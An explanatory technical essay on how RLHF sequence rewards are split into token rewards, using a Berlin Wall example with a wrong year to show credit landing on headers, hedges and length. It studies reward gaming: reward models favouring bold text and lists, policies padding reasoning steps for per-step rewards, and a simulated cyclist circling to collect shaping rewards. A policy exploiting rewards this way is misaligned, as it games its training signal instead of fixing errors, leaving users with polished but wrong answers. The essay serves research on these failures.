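# Token-level rewards that favour formatting, hedging and length over the actual error

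## Token rewards and the two ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the second model's scores then guide the training of the first. Each score covers a whole answer, but a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a single number has to guide hundreds of separate choices. Since 2024 several research groups have tried to give more precise guidance by splitting the score into a reward for each token. But the split can be wrong. If an answer contains a false date, for example, the rewards may go to the heading above the date and the polite caveat after it, and training then does little to correct the date.

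### From preference pairs to a score

The language model under training is the policy: given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model that scores its responses is the reward model. Developers usually make one out of a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The two scores give a predicted probability:

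P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and a score of −3 is neither good nor bad by itself.

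The person chooses between whole responses and doesn't mark individual words. Suppose the chosen response has the right date and bullet points, and the rejected one has neither. That pair fits "correct dates are good" and "bullet points are good" equally well, and only pairs in which one feature appears without the other can show which is right. A small share of lopsided pairs can make a reward model favour formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a preference dataset without lists and found that it favoured the version with a list 51% of the time when two responses were otherwise identical. After they added 0.7% more pairs, with the list version winning every time, the figure was 77.5%.

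### What PPO and GRPO do with the score

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses and the reward model gives each whole response a score, called the sequence reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the probability of each token according to the advantage, which measures how much better than expected a response or token did. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, defines a single token's advantage in the usual way, as the expected reward once the policy has picked that token minus the expected reward just before.

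The two common algorithms estimate the expected score differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final score from any point in the response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in the top response gets +1.4, including any that are wrong. Both algorithms also limit how far one update can move the policy, and usually penalise drift from the starting model.

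PPO looks better placed here because its value model can give different tokens different advantages. However, the value model has to learn those differences from a reward that is normally zero until the response ends (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *DeepSeekMath* gives this as one reason an accurate value model is hard to train. The drift penalty applies at each token, but it doesn't show which tokens people liked.

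*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The policy's response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. All of it goes to the marker that ends the response, while "Yes", which Li and colleagues regard as the deciding word, gets zero. But the score alone doesn't identify "Yes" as the deciding word. Zhang estimates that an RLHF response runs to about 500 tokens, and there are endless ways to divide one number among them. Sampling many responses helps somewhat, because a wrong date loses probability over time if responses containing it score lower on average. This is slow and noisy, and it works only where the reward model's score depends on the date.

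### Splitting the score

Reward redistribution means splitting the sequence reward into token rewards, also called dense credit. Most methods take the split from the reward model's own workings:

- Attention: Chan and colleagues give each token a share in proportion to the attention weight it gets in the reward model's last layer.
- Prefix-score differences: Li and colleagues score the response again after every token and credit each token with the change.
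- Shapley values: Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, credit each stretch of text with what it adds to the score, averaged over many combinations of the other stretches.
- Gradients: Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how far the score would move if a blank token replaced each token, and Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, estimate whether GRPO's push on each token would raise the score.

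*S2T-RLHF* (2026) instead trains a small network alongside the policy to predict the weights within each sentence. The weights cannot be negative, so a false word and the true words around it get rewards of the same sign. Cao and colleagues raise a similar objection to attention weights, which cannot be negative either.

The size of the rewarded unit also matters. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that many tokens are fragments such as "Brit" or "cod", whose contribution depends on what comes next, so they prefer to reward short phrases. Years can be fragmented too. If the tokenizer splits 1987 into "198" and "7", and the right year is 1989, only the second token is wrong.

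Token rewards are return-preserving if they add up to the sequence reward, apart from an added constant or a positive scaling factor. Chan et al., Li et al. and Cao et al. argue that their methods leave the best possible policy unchanged. But that policy is only the best according to the reward model, so if the reward model overrates headings, the policy still produces too many of them.

### An example response

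Suppose someone asks when and why the Berlin Wall fell, and a policy produces this:

> **The Fall of the Berlin Wall**
>
> The Berlin Wall fell in November 1987, after East Germany announced that its citizens could cross the border. Some details may vary between sources.

The year should be 1989. The rest of the sentence is true. The header repeats the question's subject, and the closing hedge attaches to nothing in particular. Suppose also that the sequence reward is +0.2. Here are two invented ways to split it:

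| Part of the response | Well-placed rewards | Misplaced rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Header in bold | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| "The Berlin Wall fell in November" | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| "1987" | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| "after East Germany announced …" | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Closing hedge | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Sum | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Both columns are return-preserving, so their sums do not distinguish them. The well-placed column has its lowest reward on the year, while the misplaced column has its lowest reward on a true clause, its highest on the header, and no penalty on the year.

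### Faithful to the reward model, or error-locating

Whether the misplaced column is a mistake by the redistribution method depends on the reward model. One could change only the year, from 1987 to 1989, and score the response again. If the score stays the same, 0.0 is an accurate reward for the year in the sense that the year had no effect, and the fault is in the reward model.

So two properties need separate names. Token rewards are faithful to the reward model if they correctly report which tokens moved its score. They are error-locating if they fall lowest on the tokens that are actually wrong. Neither property implies the other:

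| | Error-locating | Not error-locating |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The reward model scores the response lower because of "1987", and the token rewards put that loss on "1987". | The reward model adds to the score for bullet points and gives the same score whatever the year. The token rewards correctly put the gain on the bullet points. |
| Not faithful | The reward model gives the same score whatever the year, but the method marks down every numeral, so "1987" happens to come out lowest. | The reward model scores the response lower because of "1987", but the method puts the loss on the closing hedge. |

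The top right cell causes the confusion because the redistribution method has worked correctly there. A more exact method would only assign the reward for bullet points more precisely. The reward model needs repair in that cell, whereas in the bottom right cell the reward model is fine and the method needs replacing. The result in the bottom left cell is luck, which a response with the correct year would reveal, since that year would be marked down too.

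There is good evidence that cases in the top right cell occur. Zhang and colleagues took responses containing a given format, removed the format, and had several preference models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. FsfairX, an open reward model, favoured the version with bold text 95.5% of the time, and another, ArmoRM, did so 98% of the time. The two versions differ only in the bold markers, so the markers account for the whole gap in score, and faithful token rewards must assign it to them. The models did not favour every format, however. ArmoRM was close to neutral on lists, at 50.5%, and FsfairX favoured emojis in only 15% of pairs.

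*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with a factual error, in which two responses explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, has bold phrases and invents an "autumn hormone"; the other is short, plain and correct. FsfairX gave the false response −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the formula above, this lead of 0.0156 amounts to a predicted preference of 50.4% for the false response, which is almost a tie. If these two responses were the whole group, GRPO would still give them advantages of +1 and −1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation does this to any gap between two scores. In practice groups are larger and the effect is weaker (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question). This is also a single example, and the two responses differ in length and layout as well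 as in truth.

The literature does not always distinguish the two properties. Wu and colleagues write that the "culprit" tokens of an erroneous step get the heaviest penalty, but their method directly measures only how strongly each token affects the reward model's score. Whether the influential token is also the mistaken one needs a separate test. Li and colleagues' claim concerns only faithfulness. They suggest that attention-based rewards did worse than plain PPO in their question-answering experiment because attention weights miss the reward model's true credits. Zhang warns more generally against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified quantity called credit.

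Locating the error in specific tokens doesn't work when a response is bad because of what it leaves out, since the missing text has no tokens to penalise.

### When format and hedging are part of quality

A surface feature is a property of a response that can change while its claims stay the same. The usual examples are formatting, length and connective words. Many are easy to count. Shinoda and colleagues measure length in characters, count paragraphs by blank lines, and count bold text and exclamation marks by their symbols. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Vagueness fits the definition badly, because replacing "reduces visceral fat" with "helps with weight" weakens the claim. Hedging is a borderline case, because some hedges also weaken a claim. Adding "Some details may vary between sources"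 leaves the claim about 1987 unchanged, but writing "probably in 1987" makes it weaker.

A reward on a surface feature can be right. If a user asks for a table, the table's layout is part of a good response and should be rewarded. People often like structure even when they haven't asked for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of widely used reward models. When only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned nothing from this would predict people's preferences poorly.

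Whether a model rewards formatting too much depends on the standard used. Zhang and colleagues call a model unbiased if it picks the formatted version about 50% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the model with people. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature, and used the human preference rate as the target. The reward models disagreed with the human majority least often on list structure, in roughly 15% of cases, compared with more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness. Human preference seems the better standard for judging a reward model, since the 50% standard would count a reasonable liking for lists as a fault. But it misses any error that raters overlook, as may happen when a rater likes a response's header and doesn't check the year it gives.

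None of these feature lists includes hedging, but context matters at least as much there. Suppose the Berlin Wall response had ended with "I am not certain of the year". That hedge would be warranted, because the year is wrong and the hedge gives the reader a reason to look it up. A positive reward on those words would be correct, and the token rewards would still be error-locating as long as "1987" had the lowest reward.

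## How misplaced credit changes what a policy learns

In the Berlin Wall example, the misplaced rewards gave the header +0.2 and the wrong year nothing. How much harm this does depends on how the training algorithm uses the rewards. Some algorithms add up all the rewards that follow a token before adjusting that token's probability, so the errors can cancel. Others use each token's reward or weight almost unchanged, so errors in the credit carry over into the update.

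### The policy gradient with token rewards

A response consists of tokens y_1 to y_T, and s_t is the prompt plus all the tokens before y_t. The policy π, with parameters θ, gives y_t the probability π(y_t | s_t). Training adjusts θ to raise J, the average sequence reward R over the responses the policy generates. The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest.

J is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. The derivative of a probability p equals p × ∇log p, which turns the derivative of this sum back into an average over sampled responses (written E). A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Together these give

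∇J = E[ R × Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

Each ∇log π(y_t | s_t) is the change in θ that makes y_t more likely. Here, the update multiplies this term by the same R for every token in the response.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the average of ∇log π(y_t | s_t), weighted by those probabilities, is zero. Therefore, at each position, subtracting from R a number determined before the policy picks y_t, called a baseline, leaves the average gradient unchanged. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for text generation in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that, in general, a baseline may depend on anything before the choice, but not on the choice itself or on what follows it.

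Now replace R with token rewards r_1 to r_T that add up to R. If each reward depends only on the text up to its own token, then r_1 to r_(t−1) were settled before y_t. They are a baseline, so the algorithm can drop them and keep the return from t onwards:

G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

∇J = E[ Σ_t G_t × ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

PPO routinely drops past rewards in this way. This is valid only if early rewards do not depend on later tokens.

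He et al. conclude that the sequence reward alone gives the right gradient on average, if true token rewards exist and add up to the sequence reward. Good token rewards can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, so that training needs fewer samples.

### Prefix-score differences

In the method of Li and colleagues, r_t = S_t − S_(t−1), where S_t is the reward model's score for the prompt plus the first t tokens. In the sum of these rewards every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total is S_T − S_0, the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, and the return from token t is

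G_t = S_T − S_(t−1)

The policy had not yet picked y_t when S_(t−1) was settled, so S_(t−1) is a baseline. Take a three-token response whose prefix scores are 0 for the prompt and then 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0:

| Token | Prefix score after it | Token reward | Return from it onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +0.8 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The second token has a negative reward but a positive return. If the policy had picked a different second token and the response had ended with a score of 0.6, that token's return would have been 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The two returns differ by 0.4, as do the two final scores, and the intermediate score of 0.7 has no effect.

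The 0.8 could be badly wrong and the average update would still be right. Say the policy picks each of the two candidates half the time. The update to the better token's logit (the raw number behind its probability) is half the return when the policy picks it, and minus half the return when the policy picks the other:

| Baseline | Update after the better token | Update after the worse token | Average |
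|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one reward at the end) | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| 8 | −3.5 | +3.7 | +0.10 |

With a baseline of 0.8, every sample gives the right update. With a baseline of 8, the updates point in opposite directions and almost cancel, so it takes a great many samples to reveal the +0.10. Bad credit here therefore slows training but doesn't change what the policy learns on average.

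The 0.8 works so well because it is the average of the two final scores, 1.0 and 0.6. *OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal advantage of a token as the change in the expected final score when the policy adds that token. A reward model's score for half a response may be far from that expectation. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a thesis proposal by a co-author of *SCAR*, objects that scores for partial responses are inaccurate because such responses lie outside the reward model's training data. The objection is fair, but with full returns the inaccuracy only adds noise.

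### Potential-based shaping

The cancellation is a case of an older theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards one can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer is a reward for moving from state s to state s′ of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding this F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Conversely, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward of another form may make a worse policy optimal.

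*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, lists the conditions for the undiscounted case, where γ = 1. Every policy must eventually reach an end state that it can't leave and that yields no further reward, and the potential of that state must be zero. Text generation with a length limit meets these conditions if the state is the text so far and the potential is the prefix score for unfinished text and zero once the response ends. Adding the F defined by this potential to a single reward at the end gives exactly Li and colleagues' token rewards.

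Klassen also notes that shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(s) under every policy. The expected return after any action from that state falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. This result is stronger than showing that shaping preserves the best policy, because it also applies to the imperfect policies that exist during training.

### Discounting and short horizons

The intermediate scores cancel only in the full, undiscounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return of the first token above is 0.8 − 0.09 + 0.243 = 0.953. The scores 0.8 and 0.7 no longer drop out, and both depend on the first token, so they cannot serve as a baseline. The effect grows with length. At a discount factor of 0.99, the final score has a weight of only 0.7% in the return of a token 500 places earlier, and the rest of the weight falls on the intermediate scores. The γ in front of Φ(s′)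 in Ng and colleagues' formula prevents this, but a plain difference of prefix scores lacks that factor. Li and colleagues define a discount factor below 1 but derive their total without discounting. Cao and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in all three of their tasks.

PPO has a second setting with a similar effect. It usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. Let V(s_t) be the value model's prediction of the rewards still to come. GAE first measures how much better each step went than predicted, and then adds up the current and later surprises with shrinking weights:

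δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

advantage_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

With γ = λ = 1, all the predictions cancel except −V(s_t), which is a baseline, so even a useless value model causes no bias. With λ below 1, the estimate is unbiased only if the value model is accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point. At that setting, a surprise 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%.

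A header might immediately raise the prefix score by 0.8, only for the score to fall by the same amount a hundred tokens later, when the reward model has more of the answer to go on. The header's full return is then zero. If the value model predicts zero everywhere, as an untrained one might, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives the header an advantage of about +0.795. An accurate value model would lower its prediction by 0.8 as soon as the header appeared, making the header's advantage zero. Prefix-score differences are therefore harmless on average when γ and λ are both 1. Otherwise, whether they are harmless depends on the value model's accuracy. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise because even unlimited samples will not remove bias.

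### Shares computed from the finished response

Attention weights and Shapley values divide the sequence reward after the response is complete, into shares that add up to the full reward. A second theorem applies to these shares. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Return-equivalent tasks have the same best policies. Reward redistribution meets a stricter condition, since the total is the same for every episode. The theorem doesn't require the reward at a step to depend only on the current state and action, so it covers shares that depend on the whole response.

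Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe the best possible redistribution of reward. In a task with one reward at the end, the expected reward for each action should equal the change in the expected final reward since the previous action. Expected future reward is then zero, so a step's value can be learned by averaging its immediate reward. The best redistribution depends on the policy, so it changes during training, whereas a frozen reward model's scores for a given text do not. Their system learns its redistribution during training. On 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 and slower on 20.

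Cao and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' theorem but never write down a potential. Instead, they show that Shapley rewards and the single end reward give the same total for every response, and their proof relies on this equality. A potential may depend only on the text so far, but the Shapley share of an opening phrase also depends on the words after it. Chan and colleagues do propose a potential for attention weights, which the next section examines.

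Equal totals do settle which policy is best. They don't settle whether the gradient leads there, because PPO drops past rewards, and that step was valid only for rewards that don't depend on later tokens. Take a policy that always writes a header and then a year, choosing 1989 or 1987 with equal probability:

| Year | Sequence reward | Header's share | Year's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 (right) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
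| 1987 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both rows add up correctly. An attention-based split would produce them if the reward model put 10% of its attention on the right year and 50% on the wrong one. When PPO updates the year, it ignores the header's reward because the header came earlier. That reward favoured 1989 by 0.9 to 0.3, and without it 1989 gets 0.1 and 1987 gets 0.3. The average update to the logit of 1989 is therefore −0.05, although the true gradient is +0.10. Training makes the wrong year more likely, even though the best policy still writes 1989. A perfect value model wouldn't help, because it would predict 0.2 before the year, giving advantages of −0.1 for 1989 and +0.1 for 1987.

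Shapley values are less likely to reverse the sign of the update, though they can shrink it. Suppose the reward model scores the header alone at 0.6, either year alone at 0, the header with 1989 at 1.0 and the header with 1987 at 0.6. The year 1989 contributes nothing if added before the header and 0.4 if added after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. The value for 1987 is zero. Half of the 0.4 advantage goes to the header and doesn't affect the update, which has the right sign but is +0.05 instead of +0.10.

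One partial remedy is to blend the dense rewards with the original end reward. Cao and colleagues do this, giving the dense part a weight of 0.8 in two tasks and 1.0 in the third. In the attention example, a weight of 0.8 shrinks the error from −0.05 to −0.02, and the sign becomes correct only when the weight is below two thirds. An algorithm could also keep the past rewards, but then every token gets the full total and splitting the score has no effect. Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences between successive predictions to attributions that use later information, mainly because such attributions tend to be noisy. The bias from dropped rewards is another reason to prefer differences.

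### Weights on a shared advantage

Methods built on GRPO often multiply the response's single advantage A by a weight for each token, so that token t gets w_t × A, instead of assigning a reward to each token. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) uses non-negative weights that sum to 1 over the response. *MemCalib* (2026) uses weights between 0 and 4 that average 1, which keeps the response's mean advantage the same. Neither rule gives the protection that prefix-score differences have, because the policy learns from each token separately and fixing the sum or mean constrains only the response as a whole.

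Suppose that headers occur in responses that win 60% of their comparisons and wrong dates in responses that win 40%, and that the advantage is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average push on each is:

| | Wins | Uniform credit | Weight | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20 | 2.2 | +0.44 |
| Wrong date | 40% | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.20 | 0.2 | −0.04 |

Under uniform credit, the policy learns to add headers and to drop wrong dates equally fast, but with the weights it learns to add headers eleven times as fast as it learns to drop wrong dates. The weights can easily average 1, for example with two header tokens, three date tokens and a weight of 1 on every other token. Training also stops at some point, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model gets stronger the further the policy has moved. If that penalty isn't reweighted too, a push of −0.04 moves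 the policy only about a fifth as far as −0.20 would before the penalty balances it.

The sequence reward still rises. If separate parameters control the header and the date, and the true gradients on them are +0.20 and −0.20, a small update raises the expected reward in proportion to 0.20 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.096. Under uniform credit the figure is 0.08. The misplaced weights raise the reward more here because the update is larger overall, but uniform credit would raise it more if the updates were the same size. A chart of rewards during training would still show a higher reward with the misplaced weights, even though the dates hardly changed.

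In this example, the weights changed the size of each push but not its direction. If the weight depends only on the text before the token, the average push at each position always keeps its direction. The direction can change if the weight varies with the outcome. For example, if wrong dates get a weight of 1.0 in winning responses and 0.5 in losing ones, the push becomes 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.10, so the policy learns to write more wrong dates. Weights that sum to 1 over a response always depend somewhat on later tokens, because the sum includes those tokens' weights.

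Even with uniform weights, the sum-to-1 rule penalises each token less in a longer losing response. Each token gets −1/500 in a losing response of 500 tokens and −1/1,000 in one of 1,000 tokens, which is half the penalty per token. Lafuente-Mercado notes this factor of 1/T and adopts the rule for a reasonable purpose, to keep long responses from getting larger updates merely because they have more tokens.

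To limit the damage from attribution errors, Wu and colleagues give every token in a reasoning step the whole step's reward, then add the attribution scores, scaled by an adjustable factor. In the header example, an equal blend of uniform and attribution-based credit gives weights of 1.6 and 0.6 and pushes of +0.32 and −0.12. *SHAPE* (2026) instead estimates an advantage for each segment of the reasoning and reweights tokens only within the segment, on the grounds that reweighting one noisy reward for the whole response often amplifies the noise. This limits how widely credit can be misplaced, since extra weight on a header in one segment can't reduce the weight on a date in another.

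### Step scores and teacher signals with no fixed total

In all the cases so far, the underlying objective was still the sequence reward. Some methods add rewards that don't have to sum to a fixed total, such as a score for each reasoning step or a bonus for each token to which a stronger model assigns high probability. These rewards change the objective, so a different policy may maximise it.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point and the best policy is to ride in circles forever. Klassen also cites a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, in which a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it.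 It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Basing the bonus on a potential removes the problem, because a move back then loses an extra 3 points and the round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

When each step is rewarded, a language model can increase its total reward by writing more steps. If a correct final answer earns 1 point and each tidy-looking step earns 0.1, a correct answer in five steps earns 1.5 points, while a wrong answer padded to twenty steps earns 2.0. Placing the 0.1s more accurately within each step wouldn't help, because the objective itself favours padding. The same can happen if the algorithm gives every token in a well-scored step the step's full reward and adds these up, because longer steps then earn more.

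Rewarding each step for the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer avoids this. The changes add up to the final estimate minus the first, so a step that only repeats earlier work earns nothing. Free-standing step scores are not always harmful, since Ng and colleagues' converse does not rule out tasks in which other kinds of reward happen to preserve the best policy, but one has to show this for each task.

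Teacher signals change the objective in the same way. If a token's reward is the probability a stronger model assigns to it, the policy learns to write what that model would probably write, including its hedges and stock phrases, whether or not these raise the sequence reward.

### Exact credit for a flawed score

Both theorems take the sequence reward as given. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 for a header and gives the same score whichever year a response states. Suppose also that half of the policy's responses have a header and half have the wrong year. The ideal redistribution credits +0.25 to a header, −0.25 to its absence and nothing to the year. These token rewards are return-preserving, faithful to the reward model and free of noise.

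With a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(R/β), where R is the response's total reward, and rescales. At β = 0.2, the value Cao and colleagues used in two of their tasks, a header that adds 0.5 to the reward becomes more likely by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, in odds. The share of responses with a header rises from 50% to 92%, and the year is still wrong half the time. A single reward at the end of the response has the same optimum but takes more samples to reach it.

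## Attention weights as credit

Few sources of token rewards take less computation than the reward model's own attention. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, computes attention weights every time it scores a response. In 2024 Chan and colleagues used these weights as token rewards in a method they named Attention Based Credit (ABC). It needs no additional model and almost no extra computation, and it became a baseline for later methods, such as the one Cao and colleagues based on Shapley values.

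### Splitting the score

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In an attention step, the new vector at position t is a weighted average over positions i:

new vector at t = Σ_i α_(t,i) × v_i, where α_(t,i) is proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

The network computes v_i and k_i from the old vector at position i, and q_t from the old vector at position t. The number d is the dimension of q_t and k_i. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights.

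The reward model reads its score off the last position, so ABC takes the weights at that position in the last layer and averages them over the heads. It then rescales them so that the weights on the response's own tokens add up to 1. With α_t for the resulting share of token t and R for the sequence reward, the token rewards are

r_t = β × α_t × R, plus (1 − β) × R at the last token

The mixing weight β ranges from 0, which is ordinary RLHF, to 1, where the attention weights alone determine how the reward is split among tokens. The usual drift penalty is added to this reward.

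Suppose the reward model scores the Berlin Wall response at 2.0, with these invented attention shares:

| Part of the response | Attention share | Token rewards (β = 1) | Return from here onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header in bold | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| "The Berlin Wall fell in November" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| "1987" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "after East Germany announced …" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Closing hedge | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

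PPO uses the returns in the last column. A token's return is R × (1 − β × the total share of all earlier tokens), so the wrong year has a return of 1.0, although its own reward is only 0.2. The closing hedge has the second-largest share but the smallest return. A high share on the header mainly weakens the signal for all later tokens.

### What the optimality proof establishes

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping. They define the potential of an unfinished text as the final score multiplied by the attention shares of the tokens so far.

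However, a potential may depend only on the text so far, and in the earlier example the header's share also depended on the year that came after it. Chan and colleagues define the final score as the score of the response the current policy would write from the text so far. If the policy always picks its most probable token, there is only one such response. For sampled text they suggest taking an average, but ABC splits the score of the one response the policy sampled. Even without sampling, this potential changes whenever the policy does, whereas the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes one fixed potential for all policies.

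The potential also ends at the full score instead of zero. In the version of ABC without β, the extra rewards add up to R, which doubles the total to 2R. True shaping would add the same constant to every response.

The conclusion about the best policy still holds because of return equivalence. The shares add up to 1, so the total is βR + (1 − β)R = R for every response. This includes β = 1, where Chan and colleagues say their proof would fail.

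Return equivalence doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy, as the header example showed. Chan and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they say that ABC could have no downside for finding a reward-maximising policy. The abstract of their ICML 2024 version still claims that ABC is equivalent to potential-based shaping, and Cao and colleagues repeat this claim.

### Shares that all have the same sign

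Because attention weights are never negative, every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since if a response has good and bad parts and both draw attention, ABC rewards both or penalises both. They expect the damage to be limited, partly because a mixed response should score close to zero and so have little effect on training.

The effect of splitting a score by attention depends on where zero is, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under ABC with β = 1, adding 10 to every score adds 10 × α_t to the reward of token t. Suppose a response consists of a header and a year, and the reward model gives it 1.0 whichever year it states. If the year receives 50% of the attention when it is 1987 but only 10% when it is 1989, with the rest on the header, its return is 0.5 for 1987 and 0.1 for 1989. Training then favours 1987,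 even though both responses have the same score. If every score were 2 points lower, the returns would be −0.5 and −0.1, and training would favour 1989. With a single reward at the end, both years would have the same return wherever zero was. Subtracting the average score before splitting would reduce the problem.

Chan and colleagues suggest that attribution methods with positive and negative values might do better, though they would take more compute. Wu and colleagues ran the one test of this idea with gradients. They rewarded the tokens that raised a reasoning step's score and penalised those that lowered it, and this did worse than using only the size of each token's influence. Their scores are approximations, so some of the signs may have been wrong.

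### Density and placement

ABC changes two things at once. It spreads the reward over the response (density), and it gives some tokens more than others (placement). Chan and colleagues included a uniform-credit control, which spreads the reward but gives every token the same share. They compared the three ways of paying out the reward on three tasks, with the same PPO settings within each task:

- Sentiment: GPT-2, a small language model, continued film reviews. The reward was a classifier's raw score for "positive" minus its raw score for "negative".
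- Summarisation: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. The reward model came from about 92,900 human comparisons of summaries.
- Dialogue: a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single questions, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness scored the answers.

The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

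| Task | Attention | Single end reward | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summarisation | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

In dialogue, ABC gained 0.77 over the single end reward, and uniform credit gained 0.66, about 86% as much. Uniform credit contains no information about which words matter, so attention is not needed to explain most of the dialogue gain. In summarisation, the intervals overlap and there may be no difference.

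The sentiment task gives the best evidence that the placement of credit matters. On that task, uniform credit did worse than the single end reward, and ABC beat uniform credit by 1.72. When Chan and colleagues took the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model, the reward was only slightly higher than with uniform credit and roughly level with the single end reward. Equally dense rewards thus gave quite different results depending on where the weights came from. On the same task, the reward rose steadily as β increased from 0 to 1.

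Under PPO, uniform credit gives later tokens a weaker signal, which may partly explain its poor sentiment result. When a reward R is split evenly over T tokens, the first token has a return of R and the last has R/T. Attention shares that fall mostly near the end avoid this, so ABC's advantage on sentiment could come partly from the positions it favours, regardless of the words there. The experiment does not control for this.

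These are also averages over training, so a method can score higher by learning sooner, even if all three end at the same level. On the sentiment task, Chan and colleagues forced the policy to write reviews of set lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Runs with the single end reward failed more often at the longer lengths, although successful runs did about as well as at shorter lengths. All the dense methods, including uniform credit, stayed stable.

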